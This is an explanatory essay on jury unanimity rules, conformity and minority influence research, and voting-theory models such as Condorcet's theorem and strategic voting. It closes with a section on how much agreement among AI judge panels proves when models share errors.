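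Deutsch and Gerard tried to separate the two influences by changing Asch's set-up. Their 101 students each faced three opponents who gave wrong answers on 24 trials. Students who sat with the others and answered aloud averaged 7.1 errors in the majority's direction. Students who sat behind partitions and pressed buttons averaged 5.9, even though nobody could see them. The difference might have been larger if all of them had realised their answers were anonymous.

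In a third version, Deutsch and Gerard kept the partitions but promised theatre tickets to the groups that made the fewest errors. The average rose to 12.5 errors, even though every error hurt the group's chances of winning. Seven of the fifteen students mentioned an obligation to the other members, which nobody did when there was no prize. Jurors also share a task, and many feel that they owe one another a verdict.

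Students who wrote their answer down before hearing the others made an average of 1.7 errors when they then answered aloud, compared with 7.1 without writing first, even though they knew they would throw the paper away. Each version of the experiment involved only about a dozen students, but the difference is very large.

These experiments show that normative influence exists and is strong enough to make people deny what they can see. They don't show how much of the agreement on a jury comes from it, because a jury's majority is often right and argues for its view, unlike Asch's majority, which was always wrong and never gave a reason.

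### What a persistent minority does

A minority can also influence a majority, though more weakly. Serge Moscovici and two colleagues reversed Asch's design in 1969. In groups of six, two people working for the experimenters called blue slides green. When the pair did so every time, the other four said "green" in about 8 per cent of their answers. When the pair sometimes said "blue", the figure was about 1 per cent. The researchers then tested participants on shades between blue and green. Those who had heard the consistent pair called more of these shades green, including some who had never said "green" aloud. A minority may therefore change what people think more than what they are willing to say in front of the majority.

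Charlan Nemeth, who also ran some of the early mock-jury experiments, argued that dissenters matter mainly because they make other people think more widely. In a 1983 experiment, she and Joel Wachtler asked people to find a simple figure hidden in complex drawings. Participants who heard a majority's answers mostly copied them, while those who heard a minority's answers were more likely to find figures that nobody had pointed out. On this view, a holdout can improve a verdict without persuading anyone, provided the others keep deliberating. Nemeth's dissenters appeared sincere, so the result may not apply to an appointed devil's advocate.

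### What jurors would have decided alone

Waters and Hans (2009), in *A Jury of One*, looked for private disagreement on real juries. They used questionnaires from Hannaford-Agor and colleagues' study of hung juries in four courts. In all, 3,497 jurors had filled these in after felony trials, and 367 of the trials had enough data to analyse. One question was what the verdict would have been if it were "entirely up to you as a one-person jury".

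By the most cautious count, 38 per cent of the juries included at least one dissenter, meaning a juror who, deciding alone, would have reached a different verdict from the jury's overall result. Because many trials involved several charges, the jury's verdict could be defined in other ways, which raised the figure to 46 or 54 per cent. The article's counts show that only 351 jurors, or 10 per cent, were dissenters. Of these, 269 went along with the verdict and 82 hung the jury. The abstract mistakenly gives the share of juries with a dissenter, over a third, as the share of jurors who would privately have voted against their jury's decision.

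| | Jurors who agreed with their jury | Dissenters who acquiesced | Dissenters who hung the jury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of jurors | 3,146 | 269 | 82 |
| Reported a secret ballot | 37% | 47% | 53% |
| Timing of the first vote (1 = at the very start, 6 = only at the end) | 3.1 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| Own certainty at the first vote (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| Open-mindedness of the jury (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.0 | 4.4 |
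| Fairness of the legally correct outcome (1 to 7) | 5.5 | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Satisfaction with the decision (1 to 7) | 6.1 | 4.9 | 4.2 |

Dissenters were more likely than other jurors to find the evidence hard to understand and the law unfair. Race, education, gender and age did not predict who dissented. The dissenters who hung the jury differed from those who acquiesced mostly in their confidence. The holdouts were surer of their first vote, thought they had understood the expert witnesses better, and were less inclined to believe the police. They also felt less influential, even though they had blocked the verdict.

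Dissenters were also more likely to hold out when they had allies, as Asch's results would suggest. Juries that reached a verdict usually had only one dissenter, while half of the hung juries had three or more.

Dissenters more often sat on juries that voted early and by secret ballot, even after Waters and Hans controlled for other differences. Among dissenters who favoured acquittal, those whose jury had used a secret ballot were also more likely to hold out. Secrecy may have made it easier to vote against the others, or juries may have chosen a secret ballot because they could already see that they disagreed. Waters and Hans accept both explanations, and a survey can't distinguish between them. The same uncertainty applies to early votes, which are also more common on hung juries.

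#### How many had really given in

The figure of 269 probably overstates how many jurors complied without being persuaded, because the question was ambiguous. Waters and Hans point out that some jurors may have reported the verdict they favoured before deliberating. A juror who began by favouring acquittal, heard a good argument and sincerely voted to convict would then be counted the same way as one who gave in.

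Other answers suggest that this happened fairly often. Over 40 per cent of the dissenters who acquiesced said they had changed their minds during deliberation, compared with about a quarter of the other jurors. Dissenters who had merely gone along with the others would have had no change of mind to report. Only 17 per cent of the acquiescing dissenters kept the same position from the first vote to the last, compared with 43 per cent of those who hung the jury.

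Jurors could also have taken the question to mean what they would decide if they did not have to follow the judge's instructions. A juror who thought the law unfair might want an acquittal but vote to convict because they believed the law required it, without giving in to the other jurors. The low fairness ratings in the table fit this reading.

The survey also errs in the opposite direction, because it misses jurors who gave in but had talked themselves into the verdict by the time they filled in the questionnaire. It therefore can't measure the rate of compliance. It does show that unanimous juries often include at least one person who favored a different verdict at some point. But nine in ten jurors said they would have reached the same verdict alone, so the survey doesn't support the idea that most jurors who agree do so under pressure.

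### Does the first vote settle the verdict?

Kalven and Zeisel thought deliberation changed very little. For *The American Jury*, they interviewed jurors from 225 trials and reconstructed the first ballot in each. The side with a majority on that ballot won more than 90 per cent of the time, according to Devine and colleagues, who call this one of the most widely repeated findings in jury research. Kalven and Zeisel concluded that "with very few exceptions the first ballot decides the outcome of the verdict" (quoted in Abramson, *Anger at Angry Jurors*, 2007). Justice Douglas defended unanimity by citing the one case in ten in which the minority turned the jury around.

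The finding is solid, but the conclusion does not follow from it, because jurors have usually heard some of the others' views before the first ballot, and anyone wavering can see which way the group is leaning. In *The Hung Jury*, Hans, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues report that two in ten jurors in the four-court study remembered first voting at the start of deliberations, four in ten early on, and four in ten in the middle or later. Sandys and Dillehay had found much the same in telephone interviews with former jurors. In the survey that Waters and Hans analysed, a fifth of jurors said they had not begun to lean either way until deliberation.

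Even a truly blind first vote would predict the verdict well if deliberation worked perfectly, because when the evidence is strong, most jurors will recognize that at once and the others will after somebody explains it. Kalven and Zeisel's figure is therefore compatible with persuasion, pressure, or any mixture of the two.

Kalven and Zeisel found that juries with a lopsided first ballot rarely hung, even though many hung juries ended with only one or two holdouts. They inferred that these last holdouts must have had "companionship at the beginning of the deliberations". This resembles Asch's milder case, in which an ally still helped the subject somewhat after leaving the room, though real holdouts mostly lost their allies to the other side.

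### Is it easier to argue for acquittal?

A minority that favours acquittal may have an advantage over one that favours conviction. A juror arguing for acquittal needs only to raise a reasonable doubt, while one arguing for conviction has to remove every such doubt. Researchers call the resulting bias toward acquittal the leniency effect.

Mock juries show most clearly that a majority for acquittal is more likely to prevail than a majority for conviction. MacCoun and Kerr (1988), whose review Hans and colleagues summarise, found that mock juries acquitted 94 per cent of the time when two-thirds of jurors favoured acquittal, but convicted only 67 per cent of the time when two-thirds favoured conviction. In the Scottish experiment, too, the few juries that began with a majority for guilty mostly hung when they had to try for unanimity.

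Results from real juries on leniency are mixed. Of 89 juries in the four-court study with a strong first majority for conviction, 11 acquitted (12 per cent). Of 71 with a strong first majority for acquittal, 3 convicted (4 per cent). This suggests a tilt towards leniency, but with so few reversals the gap could be due to chance. Waters and Hans, using the same survey, report that the verdict matched a strong majority for conviction 89 per cent of the time and a strong majority for acquittal 87 per cent of the time, and see no tilt either way. If the leniency effect is strong, evenly split juries should acquit more often than they convict, but Kalven and Zeisel found that 5 of 10 such juries convicted, and Sandys and Dillehay found that 71 per cent of 24 did.

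The tilt in the defendant's favour also appears among individual dissenters in Waters and Hans's data. Of 167 jurors who would have acquitted when most of their jury wanted to convict, 59 (35 per cent) hung the jury. Of 184 who would have convicted when most wanted to acquit, 23 (12.5 per cent) did. So on real juries the effect seems to come more from dissenters refusing to give in than from their winning the others over. That makes sense if jurors find it worse to help convict someone they would acquit than to help acquit someone they would convict.

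### How capital juries bring holdouts round

A survey shows which jurors changed their votes, but not what the others said to them. *War and Peace in the Jury Room* (Sundby, 2010) describes those conversations using long interviews with 152 jurors from 37 Californian cases. The interviews came from the Capital Jury Project, a national study of juries that chose between a death sentence and life in prison without parole. These jurors had already convicted the defendant of murder and had to agree unanimously on the punishment.

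Sundby combined the first ballots in California with those from an earlier study in South Carolina.

| First votes for death, out of 12 | Juries returning death | Juries returning life | Hung juries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| 0 to 7 | 2 | 37 | 0 |

Seven votes for death is a majority, but it almost never led to a death sentence. The South Carolina figures slightly exaggerate this, because a jury there that cannot agree on death automatically produces a life sentence. California had no such rule but showed the same pattern, with only 2 of the 18 juries that had seven or fewer votes for death returning a death sentence. The leniency effect is therefore much stronger in death-penalty sentencing than in ordinary trials. Of the Californian juries, 95 per cent discussed the evidence before voting, so these were not blind votes either.

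When a large majority did favour death, it usually went through the same steps to get the holdouts to agree. First, its members grew more certain as they heard their own reasons repeated around the table, and lukewarm supporters became firm ones. Many came to believe that the law allowed only one answer, and one juror compared a holdout to somebody who denies that five times five is twenty-five. The majority then needed to explain why anyone still disagreed, and decided that the holdout was too emotional, naive about the defendant, or secretly against the death penalty.

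Next the majority questioned the holdout, which put the burden on her to prove everyone else wrong. They told her to separate her feelings from her duty, and reminded her that she had said during jury selection that she could vote for death. Many juries had covered the walls with lists of points for and against the defendant. A list tends to break a sad life story into items that each look minor, while the murder stays at the top of the other column. One woman who changed her vote said the list gave her reasons she could live with. Another worried about facing her daughter, who opposed the death penalty, so the other jurors helped her rehearse what she would say. Majorities also warned that a hung jury would waste the whole trial, and some wrongly believed it might set the defendant free.

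Holdouts then began to doubt themselves, and many changed their vote after a break rather than at the height of an argument. On one jury that stood at 11–1, the holdout asked for some space. The others "put her in the corner" while they read and chatted, and the next vote was unanimous.

Afterwards the majority consoled the holdout, often with hugs. When the verdict was announced in court, the judge would ask each juror to confirm it. Some juries practised saying "death" aloud beforehand in case a former holdout wavered.

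#### Converted or worn down

Sundby concludes that holdouts for life changed their votes only once they believed that death was the right sentence. Even those who later regretted their votes told interviewers that they had believed this at the time. Holdouts for death, by contrast, mostly gave in to avoid a hung jury, and said so. One explained that he was "not going to spend the rest of my life here discussing it". Several consoled themselves that the defendant would suffer in prison. On two juries, everyone agreed as a compromise that the case for death outweighed the case for life, and the holdouts then agreed to show mercy.

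The contrast is believable because a holdout for death could settle for a sentence that was still very severe, while a holdout for life had to help send someone to be executed, which few people would do just to end deliberations. The contrast also fits Waters and Hans's finding that dissenters who favoured the harsher result acquiesced more often.

Still, the evidence that outnumbered jurors sincerely change their minds is weaker than the evidence that they give in. It relies on memory, and much of it comes from majority jurors describing what someone else had come to believe. Jurors who voted for an execution also have a strong motive to think they were convinced, and no similar motive to invent a story about giving in.

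Sundby's interviews also show that pressure can help persuade a juror. A holdout who spends days alone against eleven people may really come to think that she has misunderstood the law. She now accepts the verdict, but partly because she was isolated. Some of Asch's students similarly decided that they must be seeing the lines wrongly. Sincere agreement is therefore not enough to show that the majority had the better argument.

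### When the judge tells a jury to keep trying

A deadlocked jury usually tells the judge, who can declare it hung or send it back to deliberate. In many American courts the judge may also read the jurors an instruction called the Allen charge, after *Allen v. United States*, an 1896 Supreme Court decision that approved one. Lawyers also call it the dynamite charge, because judges use it to break up a deadlock. In the traditional version, the judge asks jurors in the minority to reconsider their views in light of the majority's. The Supreme Court has allowed the charge even when a jury is deciding a death sentence. California's highest court disapproves of it as potentially coercive, but judges there can still tell a jury to deliberate further.

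As worded, the charge appeals to informational influence. The original version suggested that a juror should ask whether a doubt is reasonable if it has made no impression on so many others who are just as honest and intelligent. That is a fair question, but a holdout already knows how the others voted and has usually been hearing about it for hours, so the judge adds only authority and the impression that the minority is causing the deadlock.

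Even milder instructions influenced jurors in Sundby's cases. Jurors saw a hung jury as a failure and took the judge's reply to mean that they should avoid one. One juror paraphrased the reply as "you'll be here until the cows come home". When judges would not say what would happen if the jury hung, some holdouts for death imagined that the defendant might be acquitted at a new trial and switched to life to prevent it, although they had learned nothing new about which sentence he deserved.

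Saul Kassin and two colleagues tested the charge itself in *The Dynamite Charge* (1990). Their 72 participants read about a criminal case, voted, and exchanged notes with fictitious jurors. The researchers led each participant to believe that the jury was deadlocked and that they were in either the majority or the minority. Only some then received the charge. Participants in the minority who received it felt more coerced and were more likely to change their votes. Those in the majority who received it felt less pressure, and put more pressure on the other side in their notes.

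This experiment was small, and its participants passed notes to strangers rather than spending a week together in a jury room. A real holdout might resist more with an ally in the room, or less when facing eleven tired people. But the participants received no new evidence between being told of the deadlock and voting again, so the extra vote changes after the charge probably reflected compliance more often than persuasion.

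## Does a unanimity rule prevent wrong verdicts?

A unanimity rule makes wrongful convictions extremely rare if all jurors vote the way their own evidence points, but it lets most guilty defendants go free. If jurors consider when their vote will decide the outcome, the rule can lead to more wrongful convictions than a simple majority would. Both results come from mathematical models in which jurors never talk to each other. In laboratory experiments, discussion removed most of the difference between rules.

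### Condorcet's theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published his theorem on majority voting in 1785. Suppose a group must choose between two answers, one of which is right. Each member is right with the same probability *p*, which is above one half, and votes for the answer he or she believes. Their mistakes are independent, so one member's mistake is no evidence about anyone else's. If the number of members *n* is odd, the majority is right with probability

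Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every *k* greater than *n*/2,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* members are right. The theorem holds that this probability rises towards 1 as the group grows. If each member is right 80 per cent of the time, a majority of three is right 89.6 per cent of the time and a majority of seven 96.7 per cent. If *p* is below one half, larger groups do worse.

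Independence is the hardest assumption to defend. Luppi and Parisi (2013), in *Jury Size and the Hung-Jury Paradox*, note that jurors speak one after another, so an early speaker's mistake can spread to those who follow. They use this to explain why smaller juries don't hang less often. If jurors judged independently, cutting a jury from twelve to six should reduce the rate of hung juries from 5.5 to 2.1 per cent, but most studies comparing the two sizes find no detectable difference. When jurors follow earlier speakers, a large jury can reach agreement more easily than the independent model predicts. Panel members can also share mistakes without talking, which is a particular problem for AI models.

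Condorcet's reasoning also covers thresholds other than a majority. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer explain in *Elections, information aggregation, and strategic voting* (1999) that a large jury will almost always be right if the share of votes required to convict is between the chance that a juror votes to convict an innocent defendant and the chance that a juror votes to convict a guilty one. If jurors are right 80 per cent of the time, any threshold between 20 and 80 per cent works. Unanimity requires 100 per cent, which is above that range, so a large enough jury would acquit nearly everyone.

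Even with only twelve jurors, each of whom independently votes correctly with probability 0.8, a unanimity rule would free most guilty defendants. All twelve would vote to convict a guilty defendant with probability 0.8¹², or about 7 per cent, and an innocent one with probability 0.2¹², or about four in a billion. If seven votes were enough, the jury would convict 98 per cent of guilty defendants and 0.4 per cent of innocent ones. Requiring twelve votes instead of seven therefore spares about four of every 1,000 innocent defendants and frees another 912 of every 1,000 guilty ones. If half of all defendants are guilty, only someone who thinks a wrongful conviction is more than 230 times as bad as a wrongful acquittal has reason to prefer unanimity.

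### When jurors think about whether their vote matters

These calculations assume that jurors vote sincerely, meaning each votes the way their own evidence points. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) asked in *Convicting the Innocent* whether jurors who cared only about reaching the right verdict would do that.

In the model, each juror privately receives one piece of evidence, called a signal, which points to guilt or innocence and is right with probability *p*. Before any signals arrive, the defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent. All jurors want to convict if the probability of guilt is above the same threshold, *t*. They vote without talking to each other, and the defendant is acquitted unless every juror votes guilty.

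Their 1999 survey gives the example of a three-person jury in which each juror's signal is right 80 per cent of the time and jurors prefer to convict if the probability of guilt is above 0.7. Under a unanimity rule, a single vote to acquit frees the defendant, so a juror whose own signal points to innocence decides the verdict only if both of the others vote guilty. If they vote according to their signals, both saw signals of guilt. One of those cancels hers out, and the other leaves an 80 per cent chance that the defendant is guilty. She should therefore vote guilty, against her own signal. Under majority rule, her vote would decide the verdict only if the other two disagreed. Their signals would then cancel each other out, and she should follow her own.

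The argument is much stronger on a jury of twelve. If the other eleven jurors vote sincerely and all vote guilty, one of their signals of guilt cancels her signal of innocence. With ten left, the odds of guilt are 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one.

But if every juror reasoned this way and always voted guilty, the other votes would no longer be evidence of anything. A juror with an innocent signal would be back to a 20 per cent chance of guilt and would want to acquit. The model therefore settles at an equilibrium between these extremes, in which no juror can do better by changing how she votes. Jurors with a guilty signal always vote guilty, and those with an innocent signal vote guilty with some probability *x*. (There is another equilibrium in which everyone always votes to acquit, since no single vote could then change the result, but such a jury would be useless.)

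Each juror then votes guilty with probability

*a* = *p* + (1 − *p*)*x* if the defendant is guilty, and

*b* = (1 − *p*) + *px* if the defendant is innocent.

A juror with an innocent signal will sometimes vote one way and sometimes the other only if she is indifferent between them. This means that the chance of guilt, given her own signal and guilty votes from everyone else, must exactly equal the threshold:

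(1 − *p*)*a*ⁿ⁻¹ / [(1 − *p*)*a*ⁿ⁻¹ + *pb*ⁿ⁻¹] = *t*

Rearranging gives

(*a*/*b*)ⁿ⁻¹ = [*t*/(1 − *t*)] × [*p*/(1 − *p*)]

For twelve jurors, signals that are right 80 per cent of the time and a threshold of 0.9, the right-hand side is 9 × 4 = 36. The ratio *a*/*b* is therefore the eleventh root of 36, about 1.385, which makes *x* about 0.58, so jurors who have seen evidence of innocence vote guilty more often than not. Each juror votes to convict an innocent defendant with probability 0.661 and a guilty one with probability 0.915. Raising these to the twelfth power gives the chance of a unanimous conviction, which is 0.7 per cent for an innocent defendant and 35 per cent for a guilty one, so the jury acquits 65 per cent of guilty defendants.

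If only seven votes are needed, sincere voting is an equilibrium. A pivotal juror knows that the other eleven have split six to five for guilt. If her own signal points to guilt, the count is seven to five and the chance of guilt is 94 per cent, just above the threshold, so she votes to convict. If it points to innocence, the count is six all and the chance of guilt is one half, so she votes to acquit. The same method gives the results for other thresholds.

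| Votes needed to convict | Innocent convicted if jurors vote sincerely | Guilty acquitted if jurors vote sincerely | Innocent convicted in equilibrium | Guilty acquitted in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 12 | 0.39% | 1.9% | 0.39% | 1.9% |
| 8 of 12 | 0.06% | 7.3% | 0.11% | 6.7% |
| 10 of 12 | 0.0005% | 44% | 0.45% | 25% |
| 12 of 12 | 0.0000004% | 93% | 0.69% | 65% |

In equilibrium, unanimity does worse than a seven-vote rule on both kinds of error. Jurors partly make up for the strict rule by voting guilty more readily, which convicts more of the guilty but removes nearly all of the protection for the innocent. Of the four rules, the eight-vote rule protects innocent defendants best. With the same signals and threshold, a unanimous jury of six convicts 0.5 per cent of innocent defendants, and the rate rises towards 0.84 per cent as the jury grows.

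Having jurors vote one after another doesn't avoid the problem. According to *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting*, Dekel and Piccione showed in 2000 that the model's predictions still hold. Seeing the earlier votes gives a strategic juror no reason to vote differently, because she has already assumed that the others voted in whatever way makes her own vote count.

Few real jurors probably do the algebra, but many holdouts make a cruder version of this inference when they wonder whether eleven other people can all be wrong. In the original Allen charge, the judge invited jurors in the minority to ask themselves a very similar question. The jurors in the model go further, because they draw the conclusion before they have seen any votes.

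### A new trial instead of an acquittal

In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model, the jury acquits unless every juror votes to convict, while most American courts treat a split vote as a hung jury. Coughlan (2000) argued in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* that the possibility of a hung jury, along with jurors' chance to talk to each other, could make the unanimity rule defensible.

If acquitting also takes twelve votes and a split leads to a new trial, a juror's vote changes the outcome only when the other eleven all vote guilty or all vote to acquit. If they vote sincerely and are right 80 per cent of the time, a juror whose own evidence points to innocence is four times as likely to face eleven votes for acquittal as eleven for guilt. When a guilty vote against her own evidence changed the outcome, it would therefore mostly block the acquittal of an innocent person. This gives her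 good reason to vote sincerely, and Coughlan (1997), the working version of the paper, had already shown that unanimity then makes fewer errors than any other rule.

A unanimity rule would require a great many trials if jurors voted sincerely without talking. Twelve jurors would agree only about 7 per cent of the time, so an average case would need about 15 juries, or 175 jurors. Feddersen and Pesendorfer reply in their survey that a single jury of that size, deciding by simple majority, would convict fewer innocent defendants and acquit fewer guilty ones. They are right that the single jury would be more efficient, but no court would seat 175 jurors.

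The models without discussion are very unlike real juries. About 6 per cent of felony juries hang, whereas the modelled jury would hang 93 per cent of the time. Real jurors see the same witnesses, so their first impressions are less independent than the model's signals, and they resolve most of their disagreements through discussion. Any assessment of the unanimity rule therefore depends mainly on how the rule affects that discussion.

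### Would jurors share their evidence honestly?

Coughlan modelled discussion as a straw poll. Each juror privately reports guilty or innocent, everyone sees the totals, and a binding vote follows. If all jurors have the same standard of proof, they have no reason to lie. After an honest poll they have the same information and want the same verdict, so the number of votes required makes no difference.

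Jurors who know that their standards for conviction differ may want to mislead one another. A juror who would convict on slight evidence can falsely claim to have seen evidence of guilt to win over a more cautious colleague. Coughlan showed that in this case no voting rule can guarantee that jurors will answer a poll honestly.

*Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules* (Austen-Smith and Feddersen, 2005) studies the more realistic case in which jurors are unsure how much evidence the others need to convict. In its example, three jurors each receive a signal. A cautious juror will convict only if all three signals point to guilt, while a tough one will convict if at least one does. Jurors know their own type but not the others'.

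Suppose a tough juror has an innocent signal and the other two jurors report honestly. Under a unanimity rule, her report can change the verdict only if the other two both report guilt and at least one of them is cautious. In that case she wants to convict, and claiming a guilty signal will achieve that. The lie carries no risk, because if the others turn out to have innocent signals too, she can still vote to acquit, and her vote alone prevents a conviction.

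Under majority rule she has no veto, so the lie could backfire. It helps her if the other two are both cautious and both have guilty signals. But if they are both tough and both have innocent signals, her false report will lead them to convict someone she would rather acquit. She will tell the truth if the second situation is at least as likely as the first. If *c* is the chance that any other juror is cautious, this requires

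[(1 − *c*)/*c*]² ≥ *p*(1 − *p*) / [*p*³ + (1 − *p*)³]

If signals are right 80 per cent of the time, the right-hand side is 0.31, and tough jurors are honest as long as *c* is at most about 64 per cent. By the same reasoning, cautious jurors, who may be tempted to hide a guilty signal, are honest as long as *c* is at least about 36 per cent. So if the two types are fairly evenly mixed, everyone can be honest under majority rule, but tough jurors still have a reason to lie under unanimity.

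Austen-Smith and Feddersen prove more generally that a unanimity rule allows fully honest discussion only if everyone knows that all the members would always want the same verdict given the same evidence. In that case, every other rule allows it too. They also point out that members in these models have more reason to hide what they know when they know each other's biases, which is a problem for proposals that committee members declare their biases before a debate.

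Feddersen concluded in an interview for Chen (2002), *Judging the Jury Vote*, that unanimity "doesn't promote discussion as well as some people have thought". Mock juries do talk for longer when they must agree, but longer discussion is not necessarily more candid.

The theory probably fits juries less well than other committees. Jurors hear the evidence together, so the others would quickly notice if one of them invented testimony. A juror can still exaggerate how convincing they found a witness, which nobody else can check. The incentive to lie is probably stronger on a hiring committee or a company board, where members often know things the others don't.

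#### Two results more favourable to discussion

Dino Gerardi and Leeat Yariv showed more broadly in *Deliberative Voting* (2007) that once members can talk freely, all thresholds short of unanimity make the same set of outcomes possible. After talking, the members can all agree to vote the same way. No single vote can then change the outcome, so nobody gains by voting differently. Under unanimity, one member can still block the plan, so fewer outcomes are possible. The possible outcomes include bad ones, and the result doesn't predict which of them a real jury will reach.

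These models also treat the amount of evidence as fixed, so they leave out the main argument for unanimity, which is that it makes people look harder. *Deliberating Collective Decisions*, by Chan, Lizzeri and colleagues, models a committee that can keep gathering information until enough members are ready to vote. In this model, stricter voting rules lead to longer deliberation and more accurate decisions. Impatient members can end the discussion more easily under majority rule because they need less support. Justice Douglas made a similar objection to Oregon's juries.

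So we can't tell from theory alone whether a unanimity rule reduces errors. It helps if jurors would otherwise stop deliberating too early and are mostly candid with one another, but it does harm if they already have all the evidence they will get and some of them want to steer the rest.

### Tests in the laboratory

Experimenters can check these predictions because they know the right answer. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) had groups of three or six people guess which of two jars the experimenters had chosen. One jar held seven red balls and three blue, and the other the reverse. Each participant privately saw one ball from the chosen jar, so its colour indicated the right jar 70 per cent of the time. The group then voted, either by majority or under a rule that required unanimity to choose the jar that stood for conviction.

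Many people voted against their own signal under the unanimity rule. In groups of three, participants whose ball pointed to "innocent" voted "guilty" 36 per cent of the time, close to the equilibrium prediction of 31 per cent. The figure was higher in groups of six, as the theory predicts, but at 48 per cent it was well below the predicted 65 per cent.

Groups made fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule, contrary to the theory's most striking prediction. Small departures from equilibrium matter a great deal when every vote has to match. Six people who behaved exactly as the theory predicts would wrongly convict 19 per cent of the time. If those with an innocent signal vote guilty 48 per cent of the time instead of 65, and everything else stays the same, the rate falls to under 7 per cent. A few people who stubbornly follow their own evidence are enough to restore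 much of the protection that unanimity is supposed to give.

This is good evidence that the rule changes how people vote, and fairly good evidence that it doesn't increase wrongful convictions in the way Feddersen and Pesendorfer feared. The groups were small, though, and a wrong guess about a jar cost participants only a little money. Jurors in a real trial may be more reluctant to vote guilty against their own judgement, which would make wrongful convictions under unanimity even rarer.

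In *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, Goeree and Yariv (2011) compared simple majority, two-thirds majority and unanimity rules, with and without discussion. Members' interests aligned in some groups and conflicted in others. Without discussion, the three rules produced clearly different results, in the directions the theory predicts. When members could communicate, the differences shrank considerably and groups made better decisions under every rule. Members sent their messages to the whole group, although they could have kept them private.

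This result supports Coughlan and counts against the more pessimistic models, because discussion helped even groups whose members had reasons to mislead one another. People seem to be more honest than a theory of purely strategic jurors predicts. But the rule still mattered after discussion. According to Feddersen and Pesendorfer's survey, some strategic voting survived deliberation in McKelvey and Palfrey's experiments. The participants had only a simple signal to share, whereas a jury has to weigh days of testimony and may leave some of it undiscussed if it can stop early.

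### Asymmetric rules and the default verdict

A decision rule must also specify what happens when the panel disagrees. Povilonis argues against the usual American rule, which he calls "symmetrical unanimity" because it requires a unanimous vote to acquit as well as to convict.

Oregon is the exception. Since *Ramos*, its juries must be unanimous to convict, but ten of twelve votes are still enough to acquit. The state's highest court upheld this rule in 2021 because *Ramos* was only about convictions.

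Povilonis's main argument rests on the burden of proof. Requiring every juror to vote for conviction reinforces the demand for proof beyond reasonable doubt. An acquittal means only that the government failed to meet that standard, so the defendant has nothing to prove. But when acquittal must also be unanimous, each side can avoid defeat by convincing a single juror. The result is a mistrial. The government can then prosecute again, having already seen the defence's case, because the constitutional protection against being tried twice for the same offence doesn't apply after a hung jury.

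One of his examples is Curtis Flowers, whom Mississippi tried six times for the same crime and who spent two decades in prison without a lasting conviction. The case is a powerful example of what repeated prosecution can do to someone, but it only weakly supports this reform, because just two of the six trials ended in hung juries. In the other four, the jury convicted Flowers and a higher court threw out the conviction.

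The sincere-voting model shows the most an asymmetric rule could do. If twelve jurors are each right 80 per cent of the time and never talk, they acquit 7 per cent of innocent defendants when acquittal takes twelve votes, and 56 per cent when it takes ten. The share of guilty defendants they acquit rises only to about five in a million. In real courts the gain would be much smaller, because discussion already produces agreement in most cases. The rule would also help only when a jury hangs because one or two jurors vote to convict. In the survey that Waters and Hans analysed, most of the dissenters who hung a jury had wanted to acquit, so Oregon's rule would not have ended those deadlocks.

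An asymmetric rule also brings back the problem with quorums, since ten jurors who favour acquittal can ignore the other two. Povilonis thinks better deliberation matters less for acquittals, since unanimity is unlikely to stop guilty defendants from going free. The Scottish experiment gives him some support, because juries that began with a majority for acquittal nearly always acquitted, even under its stricter rule. His argument is weaker from a victim's point of view, because an acquittal is final.

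The Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court, could convict a defendant if some judges dissented, but had to acquit if they all voted to convict. *When Consensus Acquits* defends this rule. If judges are independent and honest, more votes for guilt always mean stronger evidence of guilt. But someone may have captured the court, for instance through bribes or threats, and captured judges also vote together. An honest unanimous verdict is then hard to tell from a corrupt one, while a single dissent suggests that the judges were free to disagree. The argument works only if the risk of capture is serious compared with the chance that honest judges all agree. In an ordinary case with overwhelming evidence, the rule would free someone who is obviously guilty.

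For a panel of AI judges, how a split vote is treated can matter as much as the threshold. Suppose seven models check a computer program, each is right 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. If the panel approves a program only when all seven models approve it, it will approve about one faulty program in 78,000 but reject 79 per cent of the sound ones. If it rejects a program only when all seven find fault, it will reject about one sound program in 78,000 but approve 79 per cent of the faulty ones. Treating a split as a third result, as courts do with a hung jury, avoids both of these high error rates.

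These figures assume sincere voting. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's argument would apply to AI judges only if each model had access to the decision rule, voted to get the right decision from the panel as a whole, and took account of when its vote would decide the outcome. A model that is given only a program and asked whether the program works has no such reason to vote against its own assessment.

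## How much does agreement among AI models prove?

Agreement among AI models is usually a sign that they are right, but it is much weaker evidence than the same number of independent votes would be, because models tend to be wrong on the same items. In several recent tests, panels of nine to 32 models provided about as much information as two or three independent models would. When models vote without seeing each other's votes, unanimous panels are still right more often than divided ones, but their accuracy depends heavily on the task.

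Many people who build panels assume that agreement proves more than this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats a unanimous verdict from three judges as high-confidence and a two-to-one split as medium-confidence. That would be reasonable if the judges erred independently, because three judges who are each wrong 20 per cent of the time would then all be wrong on fewer than one item in a hundred.

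### Why models make the same mistakes

Language models learn from much the same text, by similar methods, and companies often build several models on one base. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) blame this overlap for cases where the majority outvotes a model that has the right answer. This happened in a quarter of the two-to-one splits they studied. If every model's training text contains the same misconception, the whole panel can repeat it.

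Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for shared mistakes in more than 350 models. Most of their data came from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two picked the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On Helm, a leaderboard from Stanford with 71 models, pairs matched 60 per cent of the time on average, while random picks among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models and more options per question, pairs matched 42 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent for random picks.

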